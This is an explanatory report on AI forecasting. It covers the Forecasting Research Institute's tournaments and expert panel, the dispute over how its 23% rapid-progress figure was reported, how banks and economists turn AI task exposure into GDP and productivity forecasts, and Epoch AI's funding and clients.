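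## What do the Forecasting Research Institute's tournaments and panels show?

The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to subject experts and superforecasters, asks both groups to explain their answers in writing, and scores the answers once it knows the outcomes. Philip Tetlock, a co-founder, is its chief scientist, and Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, directs its research. In much of its work on AI, the institute tries to explain the disagreement over how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

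### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions about threats including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams of only experts or only superforecasters. In the third stage, the organisers merged expert teams with superforecaster teams. In the fourth, each team read another team's forecasts and arguments and revised its own. The organisers offered money for persuading others because they wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

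In the institute's 2023 report on the tournament, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The report defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3% among AI experts, about eight times the 0.38% among superforecasters. After four months of argument, few participants had changed their forecasts much, and this was also true of the most active ones.

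### Who was right so far

Superforecasters and experts tied overall on the 38 questions that the institute could score by September 2025, but they made different mistakes. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI progress that occurred, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
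| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups' Olympiad forecasts were poor. If it had been a single yes-or-no question, a forecast of 8.6% would have had a Brier score of 0.84 and a forecast of 2.3% a score of 0.95, compared with 0.25 for a guess of 50% (lower is better).

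Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, so they were more wrong about AI and less wrong about climate technology. They may have tied with the experts overall more because of this general caution than because they knew each subject as well as the experts did, though 38 questions are too few to be sure.

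Participants beat a sample of educated members of the public by a wide margin. But as individuals they did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the institute found no evidence that this median beat extending the trend. This modestly supports Epoch's practice of starting from a trend, at least over two or three years.

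The institute had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. People who feared extinction were about as accurate as those who thought it very unlikely.

### Looking for questions that would change minds

Four months of debate had not settled the disagreement, so *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) looked for the later events that would matter most to it. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and asked each for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Each person then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability substantially. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise criteria.

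One of these questions is whether AI systems will take away people's basic rights or powers on a large scale by 2030. Any of several events would count, such as AI systems freezing assets affecting at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year, stopping at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months. An outsider could check whether each of these had happened.

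Eight superforecasters then rated how informative the questions were by estimating how likely each event was and what probability they would give to extinction if the event did or didn't happen. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1%. She thinks an event is 20% likely, and would raise her estimate to 3% if it happened and lower it to 0.5% if it didn't. On average, her estimate would move by 0.8 percentage points (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5). An event that would raise her estimate to 50% but has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening would move it by about 0.1 points on average, so the question about the first event is more useful. McCaslin and colleagues use a more elaborate formula based on this principle and express the result as a percentage of the highest possible value.

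The question about lost rights scored 3.55%. A question about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective scored 6.34%, the highest score. The best of ten popular AI questions from existing forecasting platforms scored 0.28%. Among questions that close by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the platforms' questions. Those that close later were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

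Superforecasters gave the most weight to concrete harms, such as deaths. Experts also cared about how capable AI had become and whether it pursued the goals its developers intended. McCaslin and colleagues call their evidence for this difference weak. The samples were tiny. All the experts were highly concerned about AI and all the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the study can't separate the effect of profession from that of prior opinion. The ratings are also people's guesses about how they would react, which nobody can check until the questions begin to close in 2030.

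METR (2025) worked with the institute on a related pilot, with 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, to find out where people disagree about what would happen if AI automated AI research.

### A monthly panel

Since June 2025 the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts policymakers would be likely to consult, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies, and policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

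Not everyone on the LEAP panel replies each time. *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, of whom 97 were research staff at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. The mix of backgrounds seems to matter little for the results, since Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the four groups' forecasts.

Panelists give a middle estimate and a range for most quantities. The institute can score many of these forecasts against public data, such as test results or electricity use. For questions with no agreed measurement, such as whether AGI exists, it will later ask the panel and treat the panelists' answers as the outcome. Forecasters are then predicting what the other panelists will say, so the institute can still reward accuracy.

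The experts often disagree, and a single median hides both this disagreement and each expert's own uncertainty. A quarter of them gave more than an 81% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave less than 30%. Across all the questions that let people express uncertainty, about half the total variation came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

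### What the panel expects

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 | 18% | – | 10% |
| Best AI score on FrontierMath by 2030 | 75% | – | 50% |
| Year by which METR's 80% time horizon has a 50% chance of reaching eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance that most panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% | – |
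| Median year for that agreement, if it happens before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| Chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The figures are group medians from surveys between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Panelists gave the AGI forecasts in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, about half a year before METR's findings at Anthropic.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats 90% of professionals, at their 2025 standard, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. This definition is strict enough that an AI that beat every programmer and lawyer but fell short in one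 other office profession would not qualify. A footnote instead defines AGI as a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which sets a higher human standard but drops the requirement to cover every occupation.

The 2050 date assumes that a majority of the panel will recognise AGI before 2100. Experts gave that an 80% chance and, if it happens, a 50% chance that it will happen by 2050, so their overall chance of agreement by 2050 is about 40%. On the same assumption, they gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% only around 2057. These overall figures are rough, since the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

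Experts and superforecasters both now expect AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they did when the panel began. The institute asks them to rate this impact on a scale where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

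Superforecasters were more cautious than the experts in 2022 and in the panel's early waves, but by mid-2026 they expected AGI, eight-hour tasks and a serious accident slightly sooner, or with a higher probability, than the experts did. Although the two groups' forecasts are now close, the old dispute over extinction may not have ended, because the institute recruited a broader group of experts for the panel, and the people who feared extinction most in the earlier studies may be a small part of it.

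The ninth wave returned to catastrophe, using conditional forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gives a 2% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if progress is rapid. The relative increase is much larger for a catastrophe by 2030, from 0.08% to 1%.

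The same survey shows how narrowly a question must be worded to be scored. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that American, British or EU authorities would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released the models.

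Wave 10, from June and July 2026, asked about AI's benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. The median expert also expects American life expectancy to reach 95 rather than 85 by 2100 if progress is rapid. In most of the forecasts, average life satisfaction worldwide rises only from 5.44 out of 10 in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advances.

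### A 23% that was not a probability

The panel's most quoted early result came from its first wave, in which respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prizewinning novels and does years of research in days. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute's white paper, published in November 2025, reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

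The share of panelists expected to choose a scenario can differ from the probability of that scenario, just as a pollster who predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. The two numbers would always match only if everyone on the panel were certain to recognise the right scenario. A forecaster who saw a 23% chance of rapid progress would then expect 100% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress was rapid and none if it was not, which averages to 23%.

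Members of real panels disagree, so the share an expert expects to choose "rapid" can differ from the probability she gives to rapid progress. Suppose she thinks that 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and that 20% would choose it even if progress were slower. If she believes rapid progress has a 23% chance, her best forecast of the share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. If she instead forecasts a share of 23%, she believes rapid progress has only about a 4% chance. Experts with very different opinions could therefore have produced the published figure, and nobody can recover their opinions from it.

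Yarrow Bouchard found the problem while pursuing a different complaint on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), Bouchard originally objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. It included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard argued that people who expected less had no option of their own, and that the description might have pulled their answers upwards. One of the white paper's authors replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, and that some respondents had thought the slow scenario was already real.

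Bouchard also pointed to a survey the institute published in 2023. When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of one in some number, and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The author who replied saw this as a special difficulty with measuring very small probabilities rather than evidence about the scenario question. That distinction is fair, but the same difficulty applies to the eightfold gap over AI extinction in the 2022 tournament, where the probabilities were also small.

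On 14 November Bouchard added the exact wording of the question to the post and noted that the white paper had turned shares into probabilities. The author agreed to add the words "best matching" but defended the probabilities, arguing that predicting a panel's judgment is an established way to ask about things nobody can measure directly. Bouchard raised the issue again on 20 November, and the blogger titotal then raised it with the Forecasting Research Institute. By 2 December the institute had changed the text. According to the corrected sentence, the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute made the same change to its post announcing the panel.

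The new wording describes the question accurately but doesn't establish how respondents understood it. According to titotal, the white paper's footnote described a third version of the question, about which scenario the panel would pick most often, so even its authors had mixed up the versions. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said he had misread the question. It was also three and a half pages long, because it contained the full scenarios. The 23% may therefore combine probabilities with forecasts of a share.

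Karger told titotal that the point was useful but had no large effect on the white paper's results, because several pieces of evidence supported each main finding. titotal accepted that the rest of the paper stood. titotal also accepted that the institute had a good reason to ask about the panel, because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, and a direct question would then have no agreed answer to score against. titotal suggests asking experts both what they believe and what they expect the panel to say.

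The institute's AGI question avoids part of the trouble by asking for the probability that more than half the panel will agree. But the answer still combines a belief about AI with a belief about how other panelists will judge it, so a person who expects AGI soon but thinks experts will be slow to admit it should give a later date.

The correction also came after the first version had spread. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), in a December blog post about the panel, described the figure as a chance, and a copy of the November white paper on another website still describes it that way. Good Judgment had a different complaint about the institute's summaries. It said a February 2026 post on when superforecasters expect AI to beat them on ForecastBench left out nuance that was in the full report.

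### Underestimates and the search for better forecasters

Like the tournament's forecasters, the panel underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and that four earlier models had together already solved three of them.

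Later forecasts have missed by more. Experts had expected AI to score 75% on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath by 2030, but by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of the hardest tier. The April and May 2026 survey asked how long the 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. Both groups' medians were about three and a half hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from there. Even if each doubling took seven months, AI would reach eight hours early in 2027, but the median expert named 2030. METR may struggle to measure horizons that long, but that can't explain a gap of three years.

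The institute has responded by trying to find out which of its panelists forecast well. A quarter of the superforecasters had predicted a score of at least 60% on the programming test by 2030, and the institute wants to see what the most accurate panelists believe about other subjects. It has also announced a short test for identifying promising forecasters. LEAP is more useful for this than the 2022 tournament was, because the same people answer new questions about AI every month.

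Even so, it will be hard to tell skill from optimism. If AI keeps beating expectations, the panelists who always predict fast progress will score best, and they may have been right on every question for the same reason. The institute could check this with questions that these panelists would probably get wrong. It already asks some, such as how many junior staff technology companies will hire, a number the median expert expects to change little through 2040.

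No one has yet shown that accuracy on short-run questions carries over to long-run ones. More of the tournament's questions will close in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

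## How do banks and consultancies arrive at their economic forecasts for AI?

Investment banks and consultancies estimate how much of today's work AI could do and how much money that would save, then turn the result into a figure for growth, jobs or gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. They mostly do not forecast when AI will reach a given level of ability.

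### From a list of tasks to a growth figure

These forecasts usually start with O*NET, an American database that describes the work people do in more than 900 occupations. In March 2023 Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs used it for *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They judged that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, could take over 13 of the database's 39 types of work activity. Within those types, they counted tasks as automatable up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. That included working out the interest cost of financing a new building, which is level 4, but not analysing the cost of medical care in every American hospital, which is level 6. They also assumed that AI could not automate jobs done largely outdoors or by physical labour.

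They then averaged the scores within each occupation and weighted the occupations by how many people they employ. They estimated that AI could do about 25% of American work, including 46% of the work in office administration and 6% in construction. Their estimate for the whole world was 18%.

These percentages measure task exposure. A forecaster still has to assume how much companies will save on each task and how many of them will bother. The economist Daron Acemoglu of MIT did this in a paper he circulated in 2024 and published as Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978:

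productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity, how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. Acemoglu began with an estimate that 19.9% of tasks were exposed to AI, and assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for only about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of the economy. Early studies of call-centre staff and people doing writing tasks suggested that AI saved 27% of labour on average. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks, so AI would cut their total cost by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the ten years.

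That gain is for the whole decade. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) pointed out that the first draft's figure of 0.71% was only about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early studies covered tasks that are easy to learn and check. His estimate for GDP was somewhat larger, about 1% over ten years.

### From 0.7% to 7%

Goldman Sachs's best-known figure from 2023 is a 7% rise in world GDP. Changing Acemoglu's inputs one at a time shows which assumptions are needed to reach that figure.

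| Assumption | Share of tasks | Cost saving | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Companies use AI for every exposed task | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| Goldman's share for the whole world | 18% | 14.4% | 2.6% |
| The saving needed to reach 7% | 18% | 39% | 7% |

Dropping the profitability test multiplies the estimated gain by more than four. The rest of the difference comes from the assumed cost saving per task. If labour is a little over half the cost of a task, cutting the task's total cost by 39% means removing almost three quarters of the labour, so AI would have to do most of the work. In the studies Acemoglu used, AI only made people faster.

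Goldman's economists assumed that AI would replace workers whose jobs were at least 50% exposed to it, about 7% of American employees, and would speed up the work of another 63%. They said they had chosen the 50% line "for illustration". They added together the labour saved, the extra output of people who kept their jobs, and the output of displaced people in new jobs, and estimated that AI would raise American productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years.

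Goldman's estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If AI could only manage level 2 tasks, such as skimming a short article for its main point, the boost fell from 1.5 points to 0.3. At level 6 it rose to 2.9. Spreading adoption over 20 years instead of ten halved the 1.5-point estimate. Goldman put the worldwide boost at 1.4 points a year, which compounds to about 15% over a decade. That is twice its headline figure for world GDP, and the report gives no calculation connecting the two. Slower adoption in poorer countries, which Goldman expected, may explain part of the gap.

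Other researchers have put their own numbers into Acemoglu's formula. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI will raise American productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gets about 20% over ten years by multiplying 19.9% of tasks by a productivity effect of 175.1% and a labour share of 57%. But the formula needs the percentage saved in labour costs, which can't exceed 100%. A worker who becomes 175% more productive makes 2.75 times as much in an hour, which cuts the labour in each unit by 64%. Using 64% instead gives a gain of about 7%.

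*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's formula leaves out AI's possible effects on research and development, which could matter more than cheaper office work. The same objection applies to Goldman's method. Both methods assume a one-time saving on a list of existing tasks, whereas Epoch's GATE model lets the gains from AI fund more AI.

### The headline numbers, then and now

| Forecast | Figure | What it measures |
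|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2017 | Up to $15.7 trillion, or 14% | Extra world GDP in 2030 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 7%, or almost $7 trillion | Extra yearly world GDP, ten years after wide adoption begins |
| McKinsey, 2023 | $2.6 to $4.4 trillion a year | Value to companies from 63 uses of generative AI |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.66% | American productivity, total over ten years |
| OECD, 2025 | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year | Labour productivity growth in highly exposed countries |

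PwC published *Sizing the prize* in 2017, five years before ChatGPT came out. Its economists estimated how much AI would raise productivity and improve products, then fed these estimates into a model of the world economy. More than half of the $15.7 trillion gain they forecast was expected to come from consumers buying more and better goods. McKinsey started from business uses, such as answering customers' questions, and estimated what each would be worth if companies adopted it.

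In 2025 PwC said AI could add up to 15 percentage points to world output by 2035, though its less favourable scenarios gave 8 points and 1 point. That year McKinsey estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of American working hours, and put the potential value for the United States at $2.9 trillion by 2030.

Goldman has become more cautious in public, and its staff have disagreed openly. Goldman Sachs' *Gen AI* (2024), subtitled "too much spend, too little benefit?", included the views of Acemoglu and Jim Covello, the bank's head of equity research. Covello argued that AI wasn't designed to solve the complex problems that would justify its cost, and that the cost might not fall as much as people expected. According to beSpacific's *Goldman Sachs*, colleagues including Joseph Briggs, a co-author of the 2023 forecast, remained optimistic.

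Early in 2026 Goldman's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, whose name is first on the 2023 report, said that AI investment had added "basically zero" to American growth in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *AI boosted US economy by 'basically zero' in 2025* explains that most of the equipment is imported. GDP counts only domestic production, so if a company spends $100 on a data centre, including $75 on imported hardware, GDP rises by about $25. Another analyst, Joseph Politano, estimated that AI investment contributed 0.2 of the year's 2.2 percentage points of growth.

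This is less of a reversal than it sounds, because the 2023 forecast concerned what companies would gain by using AI, while Hatzius was talking about the money they spent on building it. News reports often merged the two. Maruccia, in *Goldman Sachs says AI's impact on the US economy was "basically zero" last year*, wrote that chatbots and other AI had not contributed meaningfully to growth, which is a broader claim than Hatzius made. In its American outlook that January, the bank still expected AI to raise productivity and warned of a period of growth without new jobs, according to NDTV Profit's *Goldman Sachs Sees Strong US Growth, Tame Inflation With Two Fed Cuts*.

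Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* forecasts that the use of AI will have a measurable effect from that year and add 0.4 percentage points to American growth by 2034, about a quarter of the bank's better-known 1.5-point estimate.

### Spending and power

Banks also forecast how much companies will spend on data centres and how much electricity these will use. Analysts base their forecasts for the next year or so mainly on what the companies tell investors, so the forecasts change whenever the companies change their plans. So far these plans have mostly grown.

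Goldman Sachs' *AI investment forecast to approach 200 billion globally by 2025* gives an early estimate in its title. Epoch AI later put the 2025 capital spending of just five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at $448 billion. Some of that had nothing to do with AI, but the forecast was probably still far too low. In June 2024 Goldman wrote of about $1 trillion in "coming years", which the largest cloud companies' 2025 spending and 2026 plans together already exceed. Analysts' forecasts for 2026 rose from up to $700 billion early in the year to between $725 billion and $800 billion by November, according to 方 (2026), in *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩*.

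In the same November report, Goldman's economists estimated that AI spending was adding about 0.1 percentage points to American growth. They expected the cloud companies' spending to peak at about 1.5% of GDP at the end of 2026, after which the boost would fade, because spending adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies spent $600 billion in each of two years, they would add nothing to the second year's growth. Such figures are hard to compare, since $725 billion would be about 2.4% of American GDP. The 1.5% presumably leaves out some of the money, such as spending abroad.

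Forecasts from different firms often cover different things. The research company IDC predicts that worldwide spending on AI infrastructure will reach $758 billion in 2029, according to TechRadar's *Top Goldman Sachs economist says AI barely had any effect*. A handful of cloud companies plan to spend roughly that much in 2026. IDC uses a narrower definition, so comparing the two numbers could wrongly suggest that investment is about to stop growing.

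Analysts base their power forecasts on expected AI spending. They estimate how many AI servers companies will buy and how much electricity each will draw, then allow for more efficient equipment. In 2024 Goldman expected the world's data centres to use 160% more power by 2030 than in 2023, and early in 2025 it raised this to 165%. The revision was far smaller than the changes in spending, perhaps partly because power plants and grid connections take years to build, which limits how fast demand can grow.

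Whether the spending will pay off is a separate forecast, and the evidence for it is weaker. JPMorgan Chase calculated in late 2025 that the industry would need more than $600 billion of revenue a year to earn a 10% return. *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo found no financial payoff outside the big technology companies.

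### Why nobody can add the totals up or check them

If a company saves $1 million a year by using AI to answer customers' calls, a consultancy that measures value to business would count the whole $1 million. GDP would rise by that much only if the workers who used to answer the phones went on to produce something else worth as much. If they stayed unemployed, it would rise by much less. Goldman assumed that most displaced workers would find new jobs that were only slightly less productive.

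GDP does not count some of the value AI creates. A traveller who uses a free AI translator instead of hiring an interpreter is better off, but measured output falls by the interpreter's fee.

People also confuse a one-time rise with yearly growth. MIT Sloan contrasted Acemoglu's figure with a McKinsey estimate that AI would make world GDP "grow between $17.1 and $25.6 trillion annually". Read literally, this means growth of around 20% a year. McKinsey's figure was the total yearly value of AI once companies had adopted it, and most of that value came from older kinds of AI.

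Few people check the long-run forecasts afterwards, because most have no date by which they can be proved wrong. Goldman's ten-year period begins when about half of businesses use generative AI. According to its report, the electric motor and the personal computer reached that point about 20 years after they were invented. The 7% forecast also depends on AI "delivering on its promised capabilities", so a disappointing result would not contradict it. Even in 2040, economists will have to guess how fast the economy would have grown without AI.

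Goldman left the 7% out of its ordinary economic forecasts because it considered the uncertainty too great. The bank told clients that AI might nearly double American productivity growth, but its forecast of American growth did not include this effect.

### Who gains from a large number

Consultancies sell AI projects, so a forecast that AI is worth trillions also advertises their services. The full title of PwC's 2017 study ends with "What's the real value of AI for your business and how can you capitalise?"

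Banks lend to the companies that build data centres, help them sell shares and bonds, and trade those securities. Goldman's *The Economic Potential of Generative AI* (Briggs, 2023) warns on its first slide that the bank does business with companies it covers and "may have a conflict of interest". The bank's March 2023 report adds that analysts' pay depends partly on the bank's profits, including those from investment banking, though its authors certify that business considerations did not influence their views.

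Commercial interests don't always favour optimism. Goldman also sells research to investors, who lose money if they believe an inflated forecast, and it has published Covello's doubts and Hatzius's "basically zero". Its near-term forecasts have dates, so clients can soon check them. Estimates of long-run potential deserve more suspicion, because forecasters face little consequence for overestimating. Research groups have commercial ties too. Epoch, for example, does paid work for investment firms.

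### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a March 2026 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and university economists, asked for forecasts for specific dates so that people can check them. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the team surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

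Respondents read descriptions of AI in 2030 under slow, moderate and rapid progress, much like those the institute gives its monthly panel. In the moderate scenario, AI does nearly all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and in the rapid one it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The descriptions covered what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone used it. On average, the economists put the probability of slow progress at 39%, moderate at 47% and rapid at 14%. They then forecast the economy, first without assuming a scenario and then for each one.

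| Economists' median forecast | Recent level | 2030 | 2030, rapid AI | 2050 | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Total factor productivity growth | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61% | 59% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75% | 75% | 80% |

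The 2.5% growth rate is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts the team compared it with, including Goldman's. Most of those were around 2%. The AI specialists expected 5.3% growth by 2050 if progress is rapid. No group forecast growth close to the 30% in Davidson's work for Open Philanthropy.

If AI progresses rapidly and outperforms people at most work, the economists expect labour productivity to grow 3.2% a year by 2030, about 1.3 points more than now. Goldman had forecast a slightly larger boost, 1.5 points, from AI that could manage only level 4 tasks, about what a good office assistant can do, though its figure applies only after wide adoption. In written answers, the economists mostly cited slow adoption, noting that electricity and computers took decades to affect productivity.

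The study attributes about 10 million lost jobs by 2050 to rapid AI progress. The share of adults in the labour force falls to 55% in that scenario and to 59.2% if progress is slow. Among 270 million adults, that 4.2-point gap is about 11 million people, which the team rounded down. Unemployment rises only to 6%, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed.

Economists' forecasts for particular occupations showed no relationship with a widely used set of scores for how exposed each occupation's tasks are to AI. This is weak evidence, because each economist saw only ten of 43 groups of occupations and many things besides AI affect employment. Still, it doesn't support the inference that jobs will shrink because AI can do their tasks.

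### Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

The team also broke down the variation in the forecasts by source. For GDP growth in 2030, 79% of it came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario, and 5% from their uncertainty about which scenario would happen. The remaining 16% was disagreement between economists, nearly all of it about how the economy would respond to a given level of AI. Disagreement about how fast AI would improve made up only 0.3%. By this measure, their growth forecasts would hardly be closer together if every economist adopted the same AI timeline.

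The method probably understates the disagreement about AI. The survey asked for a full range of outcomes only under rapid progress and with no scenario assumed, so the team had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios. A quarter of economists put the chance of slow progress below 17%, and another quarter put it above 60%. They also expected growth of 2.0% if progress is slow and 2.6% if it is moderate. The calculation therefore counts disagreement over which of these two scenarios will happen as disagreement about the economy. The team acknowledges a related problem, that two people may imagine different AI systems when they read the same scenario.

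Only about 3% of the experts the team contacted completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. The team adjusted for this, with little effect on the results. The team also suspects that the charts of past growth in the survey may have pulled people's forecasts towards the historical trend.

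## Who pays for AI forecasting, and does the money affect the results?

Banks have a commercial interest in their AI forecasts. Nonprofit forecasters have less to sell, but a few donors fund most of their work, and some nonprofits also work for the companies whose progress they measure. The unusually detailed list of income that Epoch AI publishes shows how concentrated this funding can be.

### Epoch's donors

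Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more. Nine came from Coefficient Giving.

| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | General support | $1,960,000 |
| February 2023 | Worldview investigations | $188,558 |
| April 2023 | General support | $6,922,565 |
| April 2024 | General support | $4,132,488 |
| March 2025 | Improvements to FrontierMath | $70,000 |
| April 2025 | General support | $8,500,000 |
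| March 2026 | Public data centre tracker | $2,740,000 |
| July 2026 | Compute budget | $600,000 |
| October 2026 | General support | $22,732,096 |
| **Total** | | **$47,845,707** |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 96% of the $50,056,707 total, and all other donors with stated amounts gave $2,211,000 combined. The next largest source was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He gave $600,000 directly, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for him, gave another $646,000.

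The list leaves out smaller gifts, the amount of a grant from Schmidt Sciences, and all of Epoch's contract income. If contracts had brought in $10 million, Coefficient's share of the combined income would be about 80%. Its share would fall below half only if contracts had brought in more than $45 million.

More than 90% of Coefficient's money was general support, which Epoch can spend on the research it thinks most useful. This limits Coefficient's control over individual studies. But Epoch would probably have to shrink a great deal without this funding, so its staff have a reason to avoid displeasing Coefficient even if the donor never asks for a particular result.

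### Epoch's clients

| Client | Work for the client |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Building FrontierMath (2024/25); an audit of its data and a verifier for its open problems (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | A joint report (2024/25); model evaluations (2025); a test of an AI mathematics assistant on FrontierMath (2026) |
| xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
| Anthropic | A small pilot for a benchmark (2024) |
| Bridgewater Associates, an investment firm | Consultations (2025/26) |
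| Sequoia Capital Global Equities, an investment fund | Research on how reinforcement learning scales (2025) |
| EU AI Office | Technical consultations (2026) |
| UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Consultations (2024/25) |

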